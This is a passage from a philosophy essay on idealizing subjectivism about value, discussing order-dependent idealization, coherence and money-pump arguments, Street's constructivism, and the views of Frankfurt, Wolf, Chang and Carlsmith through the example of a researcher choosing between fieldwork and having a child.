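| After the second book | Loyalty 0.7, fairness 0.3 | Loyalty 0.3, fairness 0.7 |

Both readers have now read both books. Suppose each manages a shop, and a friend applies for a job that a stranger deserves more. The first reader will favour the friend and the second the stranger. Since they began with the same attitudes, a theory based only on what someone with those attitudes would want after reading both books doesn't determine which applicant to favour.

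This differs from Hubin's point that reason may permit several ways of making one's desires coherent. The rule in the example leaves the readers no freedom at any step, so their results differ only because they read the books in a different order. The theorist could average the two results, but that restores the original weights of 0.5, and she would also have to explain why the average should count. Actual lives may well depend on order in the same way. Carlsmith imagines someone who meets a woman who loves the Stoics, moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and starts spending time with libertarians. If he had met someone else first, he might have reacted differently to the same people and books.

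### Letting the agent choose

The second option is to let the agent's actual attitudes select the procedure. If the boxer trusts her calm judgements more than her angry ones, calm counts in her case because of that trust. This fits the spirit of subjectivism, and the theorist doesn't have to claim that calm is better for everyone. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a procedure partly of this kind to guide a powerful artificial intelligence. As LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* summarizes it, the machine would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were, and then find the desires that converge.

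However, people's attitudes about procedures conflict too. The boxer may trust her calm self on Monday and suspect on Tuesday that her calm is only cowardice. Telling her to settle this by the best method is no more help than telling a club that can't agree on a voting system to choose one by voting under the best system. She may already be committed to a method she hasn't put into words. But if her answers about which method she prefers vary with the weather, we need another standard to distinguish her commitments from her moods.

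It is also unclear why attitudes about procedures should overrule a person's other attitudes. Carlsmith discusses someone who wants a co-worker to suffer and also wants not to have that desire. Idealizers tend to remove the spite and keep the wish to be rid of it, but both are desires. The result is attractive in this case because most of us disapprove of spite, but the same rule would remove a bully's pity for his victims if he wished he didn't feel it.

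Finally, if an agent's present attitudes fix the procedure, she can't be wrong about which procedure to use. Yet people often come to distrust a method because of where it leads. A woman who believes in weighing everyone's interests equally may learn that this method would lead her to stop caring especially about her daughter, and conclude that the method is flawed. Subjectivists turned to idealization partly so that people could be mistaken about what they should value, so it would be odd to make them infallible about the procedure that determines it. A member of a sect might endorse a procedure that consults only the founder's writings. Most of us want to say that he wouldn't endorse it if he knew more, but that appeals to his idealized attitudes rather than his present ones.

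### Procedures that approve of themselves

The third option is to use the procedure that the agent would choose after idealization. But the agent could choose differently after different idealizations, so the theorist has to specify one, and the same question arises again. To avoid this circle, the theorist could accept any procedure that the agent would approve of after going through it, but this rules out very little. The altruist would approve of the novel once he had read it. If we could brainwash someone into maximizing paperclips, we could probably also make him approve of the brainwashing.

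A more cautious theorist might require many small steps, each of which the agent approves before taking it. This would rule out the brain surgery, which the boxer would refuse. It wouldn't help with the two books, since both readers might agree to read each one. Someone can also approve every step and still end up in a position that she would have rejected with horror at the start.

The agent could check each step more thoroughly. Carlsmith considers letting ten copies of himself think for a thousand years, while another ten spend a thousand years on each step before endorsing it. But he sees no reason to stop there rather than at a hundred copies or a billion years, and he compares the exercise to a game of naming the largest number. In ordinary life we stop checking when it is no longer worth the trouble. The subjectivist can't justify stopping that way, because she says the procedure *makes*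 its verdict correct. If a longer procedure would have given a different verdict, she has to explain why the shorter one settles what is valuable.

### The price of coherence

Almost every proposed idealization tries to make the agent's attitudes coherent. Realists can say that the truth about value contains no contradictions, so an inconsistent set of views about it must include a mistake. In *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?*, Carlsmith asks what other reason for coherence there could be for people who don't believe in an independent truth. He considers three claims that many people find plausible: that it is wrong to let a nearby child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is permissible to buy such a suit rather than donate the money to save a distant child, and that there is no morally significant difference between the two cases. Someone who accepts all three could revise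 one of them, or could ignore the inconsistency and keep buying suits.

Carlsmith objects that if people merely prefer to be coherent, a strong enough desire for a suit could outweigh that preference, whereas philosophers treat consistency as a strict requirement. He agrees with them about literal inconsistency, since nobody can both buy the suit and not buy it, whatever they prefer. Similarly, someone who treats rescuing nearby children as a duty and rescuing distant ones as optional isn't treating the two cases alike, even if he says he is.

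Much of what philosophers call incoherence isn't impossible, though. Suppose a woman prefers a piano to a boat, a boat to a greenhouse, and a greenhouse to a piano. These preferences are intransitive, meaning they go round in a circle, but she can act on each one whenever she chooses between two things. The standard objection is that someone could use her as a money pump. She owns a piano and pays a pound to exchange it for a greenhouse. She then pays another pound to exchange the greenhouse for a boat, and a third to exchange the boat for her original piano. She ends up with the same piano and three pounds less.

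Carlsmith used to like this argument more than he does now. If the woman sees what is coming, she can settle on one of the three and refuse further offers. Such sequences of offers also seem rare in real life, so she might gain more by practising public speaking than by making her preferences coherent. To make them coherent, she must also give up a preference that is really hers, and the threat of losing money doesn't determine which one.

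The cost is easier to see when the preferences matter more. Carlsmith borrows an argument of Michael Huemer's about possible populations. Suppose we measure how well people's lives go on a scale where anything above zero is worth living, and compare three worlds:

- In world A, a hundred people have lives at level 90.
- In world A+, the same hundred people are at level 100, and there are a million others at level 1.
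- In world Z, everyone in A+ is at level 2.

A+ seems better than A, since it improves the life of everyone in A and adds lives worth living. Z seems better than A+, since it has greater total and average welfare and distributes it equally. Yet many people think A is better than Z, where no one's life is more than barely worth living. These three judgements form a cycle, which someone who makes them could remove by giving up any one. Fear of losing money to someone who trades worlds would be a poor reason to give up any of them.

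Some arguments for transitivity are more persuasive than the threat of losing a few pounds. In one of Carlsmith's examples, someone prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes, and grapes to apples. One lottery gives her an even chance of apples or pears, and another gives her an even chance of oranges or grapes. The first lottery seems better because she prefers apples to oranges and pears to grapes. But the second seems better too, because she prefers grapes to apples and oranges to pears. She can't choose each lottery over the other, so her preferences are inconsistent if we assume that a lottery is better when each of its prizes beats an equally likely prize in the other. Someone prepared to give up transitivity might also give up that assumption, though.

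Carlsmith suspects that theorists talk about people's "values on reflection" partly because they know how to reason about an agent with one consistent goal. They therefore treat each person as having such a goal hidden inside, like a tree in a seed. If a person has no such goal, a demand for coherence doesn't determine which one she should adopt.

### Simplicity without truth

Besides consistency, idealizers often want general principles that explain an agent's particular judgements and sometimes overrule them. In *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, Zhao calls this project radical moral theorizing when it gives great weight to consistency, simplicity and explanatory depth, even if that means rejecting many ordinary moral judgements. Utilitarianism is a typical result. He argues that radical moral theorizing may have no justification unless realism is true.

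Realists can justify preferring simple theories by treating them as more likely to be true. Suppose it is wrong to injure people, to break promises and to fail to return a kindness. On one hypothesis, these are separate duties with nothing in common. If there are *n* possible duties and each may or may not be genuine, there are 2*ⁿ* possible combinations, and only one matches the moral facts. On the other hypothesis, a single feature, such as causing suffering, makes acts wrong. If *m* features could do this, there are only *m* possibilities, and Zhao assumes that one of them matches the facts.

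If there are ten possible duties and twenty possible features, and all the possibilities on each hypothesis are equally likely, the probability of the actual pattern is 1/1,024 on the first hypothesis and 1/20 on the second, so the pattern favours the second, simpler hypothesis by about 51 to 1. A realist who didn't start with a strong bias towards complexity, and who thinks her moral judgements are fallible, could accept a simple theory even if it contradicts some of them. This result depends heavily on the assumption of equal likelihood, which a pluralist may reject because she thinks the duty not to injure people was never in doubt.

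Without moral truths for a theory to match, this justification no longer applies, and Zhao finds the substitutes weak. Convenience is a weak reason to prefer simple principles, because people make most everyday moral judgements quickly and easily, while working out which act would produce the most happiness can take a lot of calculation. Fairness might require us to treat like cases alike, and so to reject any distinction that nothing deeper explains. Shelly Kagan rejects such distinctions, and the complaint resembles Parfit's against the man who cares only about people within a mile. But most people think that drowning someone is worse than letting him drown, and would probably still think so if they learned that nothing deeper explained the difference. Every theory also has to leave some distinction unexplained.

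Some people simply like order. Jonathan Bennett, for example, traced his taste for general principles to a wish to be "whole and interconnected in my person". Zhao thinks such a taste can't justify condemning people who don't share it. He suggests that without realism, moral philosophy may have to leave most ordinary judgements as they are.

Zhao uses "realism" more broadly than usual, for any view on which there are moral truths in a robust sense, including truths that depend on minds. Many idealizing subjectivists are realists by this definition. Once they have specified the idealization, they can treat simplicity as evidence about what an idealized agent would favour. But they can't treat it as evidence when deciding how much weight the idealization should give to simplicity, because that decision partly determines what the moral truths are. When they make that decision, they are in the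 same position as people who believe there are no moral truths.

Bennett's answer may still suit a subjectivist whose theory is only about what is good for a person. If a woman wants a unified life, she can let that wish shape her own idealization without imposing it on anyone else. But the wish is one of her actual attitudes, and it may conflict with others, such as her love of doing whatever she feels like at weekends.

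### Soup and salad

Street's constructivism starts with the judgements an agent already makes and asks what follows from them. This may seem to avoid these problems, but it still has to deal with conflicts among those judgements. Street discusses someone who judges that she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chili and conclusive reason to live a long and healthy life. The chili contains nuts, to which she is allergic. Street thinks the judgement about her health prevails because it is more deeply hers, meaning that it supports, and is supported by, many of her other judgements about what she has reason to do.

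*Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes a conflict that this answer doesn't resolve. A customer in a café judges both that she ought to have the soup rather than the salad and that she ought to have the salad rather than the soup. She knows she can't have both, and she isn't merely wavering. Neither judgement is deeper than the other. On Street's view, someone who contradicts herself so directly hasn't made a genuine judgement, and only genuine judgements give rise to reasons. So the customer seems to have no reason to choose either dish, although both are tasty, filling and cheap.

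Street could point out that the customer also judges that she ought to have lunch. But Street's principle gives people reasons to take *necessary* means to their ends, and neither dish is necessary for having lunch. If the principle also covered sufficient means, and the customer aimed to end her hunger, she would have a reason to kill herself, since that would end it too. A defender could say that this reason is extremely weak. But the customer may firmly judge that she has no such reason at all, and it would be awkward for a constructivist to overrule her.

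The café case is a problem for Street, but few people are in that state when choosing lunch. Subjectivists who follow Sobel's advice to rely on likings instead of judgements can also avoid it, because the customer presumably likes both dishes. They have more difficulty with deep conflicts. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student torn between joining the Resistance and staying at home to look after his mother. Each commitment may have been central to his life, and he may have cared about both equally. Which one he favoured after reflection might have depended on the course his reflection took.

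### How much disagreement matters

Subjectivists can hope that all sensible procedures would reach the same result if continued long enough. This is a weaker claim than Smith's, that all rational agents would agree, since it concerns only one person's possible idealized selves. Carlsmith thinks the weaker claim may be true but doesn't assume it. More reflection needn't cancel the effects of an early accident. If the two readers in the illustration reread both books, the one who favours loyalty ends at 0.9 and 0.1, and the one who favours fairness ends at 0.1 and 0.9.

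Subjectivists can also say that vagueness is tolerable. No exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, but some men are certainly bald. This reply works well when the procedures differ only slightly, such as over how much the boxer should care about winning a title. It works less well for the altruist, because whether he should care about other people at all is hardly a borderline detail of his values.

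The most useful reply is that idealized selves who disagree about a lot may still agree about some things. Carlsmith thinks that none of his remotely plausible idealized selves would spend their resources on eating bricks or torturing cats, so doing either would be a mistake for him. The two shop managers disagree about whether to hire a friend over a more deserving stranger, but both would condemn sacking a friend on a false charge, since this is disloyal as well as unfair. A subjectivist can therefore say that something is valuable relative to an agent if all plausible idealizations favour it, and that there is no settled answer if they disagree. Carlsmith thinks the agent then has to choose.

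She needs a way to decide which idealizations are plausible. Otherwise the surgeon's patient would count as an idealized self, and brick-eating would no longer be ruled out. She can use the agent's actual attitudes. These may be too confused to determine a single procedure, but they will usually exclude the surgery, since almost anyone would object to it. The list of plausible procedures can be rough, because nearly any version of it would rule out brick-eating.

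What the idealized selves agree about will still depend on the attitudes they started from. Caligula's idealized selves might disagree about which tortures are best, but they would all favour torture.

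## Values discovered and values chosen

Helen is thirty-six and studies malaria. She can spend the next fifteen years running a field station a day's drive from the nearest town, or she can stay in the city and have a child. She doesn't think she could do both well. Suppose some of her plausible idealized selves would choose the station and others the child. An idealizing subjectivist then has to say there is no settled answer about which life is better relative to her. Predicting how she will feel afterward won't help her decide either, because she will probably come to love the child or become absorbed in the work, and be glad of whichever choice she made.

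Harry Frankfurt and Ruth Chang offer answers that don't depend on finding the right idealized self. On Frankfurt's view, Helen may discover that she already cares about one of these lives and can't stop. On Chang's view, she can give herself a reason to lead one of them by committing herself to it.

### What a person can't help loving

Frankfurt set out his view in *The Reasons of Love* (2004) and in lectures he gave the same year, *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right* (Frankfurt 2005). He denied that merely having a desire gives anyone a reason. A man who suddenly feels an urge to kill the son he loves has no reason to do it, not even a weak one that his other reasons outweigh. A desire gives a person a reason only if he accepts it as his own.

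Caring about something takes more than an acceptable desire. Someone may want to flick a crumb off the table and not mind if the desire disappears. A person who cares about something wants to go on wanting it and will try to revive the desire if it fades. Frankfurt thought of love as a kind of caring in which a person is concerned for something for its own sake, would accept no substitute for it, and can't start or stop caring by deciding to.

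Frankfurt called the constraint that love places on a person "volitional necessity". A mother can't help loving her daughter, so she can't help treating the fact that something would benefit her daughter as a strong reason to do it. She is also wholehearted in her love and doesn't want to be able to stop, unlike an addict who hates the craving that forces him to act against his will.

*Contemplating the Philosophy of Love*, the New York Sun's review of the book, reports that Frankfurt considered parental love the nearest thing to a pure case of love. In the lectures he said that children are valuable to their parents because their parents love them, and denied that parents love their children because they perceive some exceptional value in them. In his view, love needs no reasons and can have any cause, but "it creates reasons". Frankfurt said the same about people's love of being alive,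 which he attributed to natural selection. Someone who jumps out of the way of a bus has a reason to jump, even if she has never considered whether her life is worth preserving.

If Frankfurt is right, an attitude can be contingent and have no justification without being a whim. A person can't drop a love when it becomes inconvenient, as she could a whim, and she would resist anyone who tried to remove it.

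Helen might discover such a necessity when the contract for the field station arrives. She has decided she ought to sign it, but each time she picks up the pen, she finds she can't bring herself to give up having a child. Frankfurt would say she has learned a fact about her will, which is as real as any fact about malaria and doesn't depend on what she believed or hoped about herself.

She can also get things wrong. She may be picturing a baby and forgetting that it will become a teenager. She may think she longs for a child when she really wants to please her mother. Or she may not have noticed that two things she loves conflict. But Frankfurt thought that once she has learned all she can about herself and the things she cares about, there is nothing else to get right.

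He supported this with an argument about importance. A thing is important only if it makes an important difference. So to know that a thing is important, we must already know that the difference it makes is important, and so on without end. Frankfurt concluded that judgements of importance must rest on facts about what people care about. The argument shows that explanations of importance have to stop somewhere, but a realist can say that they stop at the badness of agony. Frankfurt needs a further reason to think that only caring can end the regress.

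His view is least helpful when someone is torn, as Helen may be. He stipulated that lovers are never ambivalent, to keep his discussion simple, and added in a footnote that a person whose loves conflict irreducibly must either cut herself off from part of herself or endure the turmoil. Parental love can't settle the matter for Helen, because it is love for a particular child and hers doesn't exist yet. At most she loves the prospect of being a mother, and she may love her research just as much.

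### Whether the object is worth loving

Wolf (2007), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, agrees with Frankfurt that love gives people a special kind of reason. When she stays up all night sewing a butterfly costume for her daughter, she isn't doing it for her own good or out of duty. But Wolf thinks that such reasons are good only if the object is worthy of love. A teenager who comes to love a cult may sign over his trust fund to it. His love explains why he does this, but Wolf thinks it is misplaced.

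On Susan Wolf's account, a life has meaning when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness" and the person actively engages with what attracts her. Someone who loves crosswords and is free to do them all day doesn't make her life meaningful by doing so, and her opinion of crosswords doesn't determine their worth.

Both of Helen's options presumably pass Wolf's test, so the test won't help her choose between them. But suppose Helen turned down both the child and the station to complete every crossword published in English. If she knew exactly what this involved and loved it wholeheartedly, Frankfurt would have to say she was making no mistake, while Wolf would say she was wasting her devotion.

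Wolf defends her account by showing that it combines two popular ideas, that people should find their passion and that they should take part in something larger than themselves. She adds that people who want to keep talking about meaning must accept some objectivity about value. Her argument is good evidence of what people mean when they call a life meaningful, but weaker evidence that anything has objective worth. Frankfurt denied that anything is worthy of love independently of what we are and what we care about.

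The addict and the fanatic are harder cases for Frankfurt. His distinction between love and addiction works for an addict who wishes he could give up the drug. But another addict may be glad of his craving and refuse any treatment that would end it. If he cares about the drug for its own sake and can't bring himself to want to stop, it is hard to see how his attitude falls short of love as Frankfurt describes it. A fanatic may be even more wholehearted. If a teenager indoctrinated by a cult knows everything about it and remains devoted, Frankfurt can't object that indoctrination caused the devotion, because on his view love can have any cause.

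Frankfurt accepted much of this. He allowed that what other people care about might require them to destroy what we love, without either side having made a mistake. The two sides may then have to separate or "slug it out". He said that someone who loved death or misery for its own sake would be irrational, but he meant that the person's will was deformed, not that the person had overlooked anything. His evidence is that the rest of us can't imagine making such choices, but a creature with the opposite loves could say the same about us.

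So volitional necessity answers the charge that basic attitudes are whims, but it doesn't justify them. As with the constitutive aims of agency, being unable to give something up isn't a reason to pursue it. Frankfurt replied that a person accepts the authority of her love as legitimate and doesn't merely submit to it, comparing this to a government that has the consent of the governed. But he also held that a wholehearted lover can't help being wholehearted, and we would be suspicious of a government whose citizens couldn't withhold their consent. Frankfurt could answer that love is part of the person's will, so nobody is imposing anything on her. That is a fair reply to the suspicion of coercion, but it doesn't show that her love is justified, since the devoted cult member could say the same about his devotion.

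Frankfurt also thought that people need some limits of this kind. *Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity* reports his argument that unless people discover things they can't help caring about, their decisions will be arbitrary and their wills too empty to be their own. The chapter disputes this and argues that a person's cares can be her own even if she could have formed others. Helen may have to hope that the chapter is right, because if she searches herself and finds that she could bring herself to live either life, Frankfurt's theory gives her no further guidance.

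### Making something a reason

Chang's theory is designed for people in this position. Chang (2009), in *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, observes that some rational people have most reason to work on Wall Street, while others have most reason to teach or to go scuba diving. She doubts that "passive" facts about their psychology explain the difference. On her view, some reasons are given to us, and we are passive towards these because we can only recognize and respond to them. When given reasons run out, we can create new ones by an act of will.

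Reasons can fail to settle a choice without being exactly balanced. If Helen's reasons for the station and for the child were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary at the station should decide the matter, but it probably wouldn't. Chang calls such options "on a par", meaning they are comparable, but neither is better and they aren't equal.

In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, Chang (2013) explains how someone creates a reason. Suppose you are dating Harry, who is in hospital. His bedpan needs emptying and the nurses are busy. If you aren't committed to him, you may reasonably think emptying it is the nurses' job. If you then commit yourself to Harry, the full bedpan may give you a special reason to empty it, although nothing about the bedpan or the nurses has changed. Chang compares the commitment to stipulating what a word means. She can make "glig" mean "clearly written, interesting,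 and insightful" by deciding to use it that way. Similarly, to commit yourself to Harry is to will that his interests be reasons for you.

She reaches this account by ruling out more familiar states of mind. The commitment can't be a belief that the relationship is specially valuable, because two people with the same evidence should believe the same thing, yet one may reasonably commit herself and the other not. It can't be a desire, because people can decide to commit themselves but can't simply decide to want something. And it can't be an intention, because intentions don't create reasons. A man's intention to cut off his thumb at noon doesn't give him a reason to do it.

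Unlike Korsgaard, Chang doesn't try to derive all reasons from the will, or to show that there is something every agent must will. Willing creates reasons only under the right conditions, and it can't turn just anything into a reason. For example, you can't make the fact that you are wearing red shoes a reason to give Harry a kidney just by willing it.

On this account, Helen finds that she has good reasons for each life and makes further reasons for one of them. If she commits herself to the station, a power cut in its laboratory at three in the morning becomes a special reason for her to get out of bed. She could go wrong by committing herself to the station when her given reasons decisively favoured the child, but if those reasons have run out, she can't choose the wrong life. She could also fail to commit herself and drift into a career, which Chang distinguishes from commitment. Helen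 might do this by renewing her research contract every year until it was too late to have a child.

It is hard to see how willing can create reasons if intending can't. Chang asks what plausible theory could make intentions so powerful, and a critic can ask the same about willing. She answers that an act of will is itself the source of the reason, rather than a condition that triggers some general principle about reasons. In *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, Chang admits that a power to create reasons by willing seems mysterious, and argues that nobody can adequately explain such a power by appealing to social practices, principles, interests or values. This makes it hard to believe in the power without first being convinced that commitments require it.

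There may be a simpler explanation. After Helen chooses the station, she starts to care more about it, her colleagues come to rely on her, and she turns down other jobs. All of these could give her reasons without any special act of will. Chang knows about such effects but thinks the commitment creates a reason before they occur. To test this, we can imagine that Helen commits to the station alone in her kitchen, and by the next morning nothing else has changed. Some people will feel that she now has more reason to go, but others won't, and Chang's theory requires the first group to be right.

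Helen can undo a commitment that she made by an act of will. Chang accepts this, and says that leaving a commitment usually has bad consequences because other people have come to rely on it. But nobody relies on the one Helen made in her kitchen. She could switch to the child on Tuesday and back to the station on Wednesday, and each day she would have special reasons for the life she was then committed to. Love is steadier, since she couldn't stop loving a child by deciding to.

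Subjectivists can't adopt Chang's theory as it stands. She remarks that someone can commit himself to serial murder, but she can deny that this gives him a reason to kill, because his given reasons may decisively oppose it. Subjectivists think that given reasons come from attitudes too. If a murderer's attitudes all favour murder, then on their view he has no given reasons against it, and his commitment might add to his reasons for it.

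### Advisers without authority

Carlsmith borrows Chang's contrast between active and passive, though he says he may be using it differently. He thinks many idealizing subjectivists remain passive in the way realists are. Both try to conform to a standard outside themselves, which for these subjectivists is what their idealized selves would favour.

Carlsmith describes a problem for a simple theory on which people should do whatever they would do if they had full information. Suppose that Helen has full information and asks what she should do. On this theory, she should do what she would do if fully informed. But she already is fully informed, and what she would do is try to do what she should. She can escape this circle only by deciding. Carlsmith notes that theories based on desires may avoid the problem, because a desire can arise without a decision. But if Helen's informed desires conflict,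 she still has to choose between them.

Carlsmith concludes that idealizing subjectivism has to be closer to existentialism than to a version of realism with fewer metaphysical commitments. An agent can't discover all her values by calculation. She has to create some of them by choosing, and she also has to choose which procedures and advisers to trust along the way. A friend told Carlsmith he was worried that his idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self and the procedure that produced it, since what someone would value under other conditions is one more fact for him to respond to.

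Such facts can still be useful. Carlsmith sometimes imagines a ghostly version of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time and replay history with different choices. If the ghost said "don't", he would be inclined to listen. Helen's ghost could follow her through both lives and might tell her that motherhood would bore her less than she fears, or that her research would save fewer people than she hopes. But even after hearing everything the ghost could tell her, she would still have to choose between the two lives.

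This changes the theory quite a lot. If Helen may reject her idealized self even when every procedure leads to it, her idealized attitudes no longer determine what is valuable relative to her. Carlsmith could count her choice as a further stage of idealization, but then her choice would determine what is valuable relative to her.

It also becomes less clear what would count as a mistake. In a later essay, Carlsmith denies that people can be whatever they want. Someone can say he loves eating bricks, but if we hand him one, we will soon find out that he doesn't. Carlsmith thinks people understand themselves partly by finding out what they are already like and partly by becoming something, and he calls this process "neither a free-for-all nor a normal form of map-making". So Helen could be wrong about what she is like now, or wrong to think that some combination of the two lives is possible.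 Carlsmith admits that he has no rigorous account of how finding out and becoming fit together. He also thinks that people who reject realism should acknowledge that they have a harder time explaining what a slaveholder gets wrong.

### What guides the choice

Suppose Helen chooses to have a child. If her existing attitudes guided her, such as caring more about family than about discovery, her choice is as contingent as those attitudes, and with a different upbringing she might have gone to the station. If nothing guided her, she seems to have picked a life as the shopper picked her tin of soup. A choice like that is too arbitrary to make anything valuable if a basic attitude is. Either way, appealing to her choice instead of her attitudes does not avoid the arbitrariness.

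Even if Helen chose her attitudes as well, she escapes the first possibility only if she made some choice that no values guided. The reasoning is similar to Galen Strawson's well-known argument that nobody can be ultimately responsible for what they do. Suppose Helen chose her present values, V₁, in the light of some earlier values, V₂. If she simply found herself with V₂, she didn't completely create her own values. If she chose V₂, she did so in the light of still earlier values, V₃, and the same question arises about those. To create herself completely, she would need an earlier self to create her, and another before that, without end. Since Helen was once a baby, the series must stop, either at attitudes she didn't choose or at a choice that no values guided.

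The regress refutes the view that choosing can free our values from contingency, but Frankfurt never held that view. He said that finite creatures can't design their lives from scratch, and that someone becomes responsible for her character by identifying with parts of it, whether or not she produced them. Chang doesn't need complete self-creation either, because on her view people start with given reasons. Carlsmith grants that people are already partly formed when they choose.

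They might also say that the dilemma leaves out the possibility that attitudes guide a choice without settling it. Helen's attitudes rule out the crosswords and leave the station and the child. Whichever she chooses, she can say what is good about it and what she gave up for it. But she can't say why she chose it rather than the other, so her choice is arbitrary only in that respect.

Carlsmith also replies that choices which create values differ from picking because they don't leave the chooser indifferent. Helen, unlike the shopper, would mind very much if someone swapped what she had chosen for the alternative. The difference is real, though Carlsmith says he has no worked-out account of it.

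However, the difference doesn't show that anything guides the choice. A father who can pull only one of his two drowning sons out of a river cares deeply about both, but he may have no more reason to save one than the other. If he saves one only because he saw him first, his choice is terrible but still arbitrary. What someone stands to lose explains why a choice matters to them, but it may not favour either option.

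Chang can add that Helen's choice gives her new reasons once she has made it. If a friend asks her three years later why she stays at the station, she can mention her commitment. But a commitment can't guide the act of making it, and Helen could have tossed a coin first and then committed herself to whichever life came up. Chang would say that Helen puts her own agency behind that life by committing herself to it, which a coin can't do. That explains why the life is hers, but not why she chose it over the other.

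Enoch would say that Helen is trying to eliminate arbitrariness by discovering reasons, but she may have already discovered them all. Even if realism is true, the values of raising a child and fighting malaria may not have a definite order, and Chang's own theory allows given reasons to run out. A realist who accepts this has to tell Helen, as Carlsmith does, that she must choose without a decisive reason.
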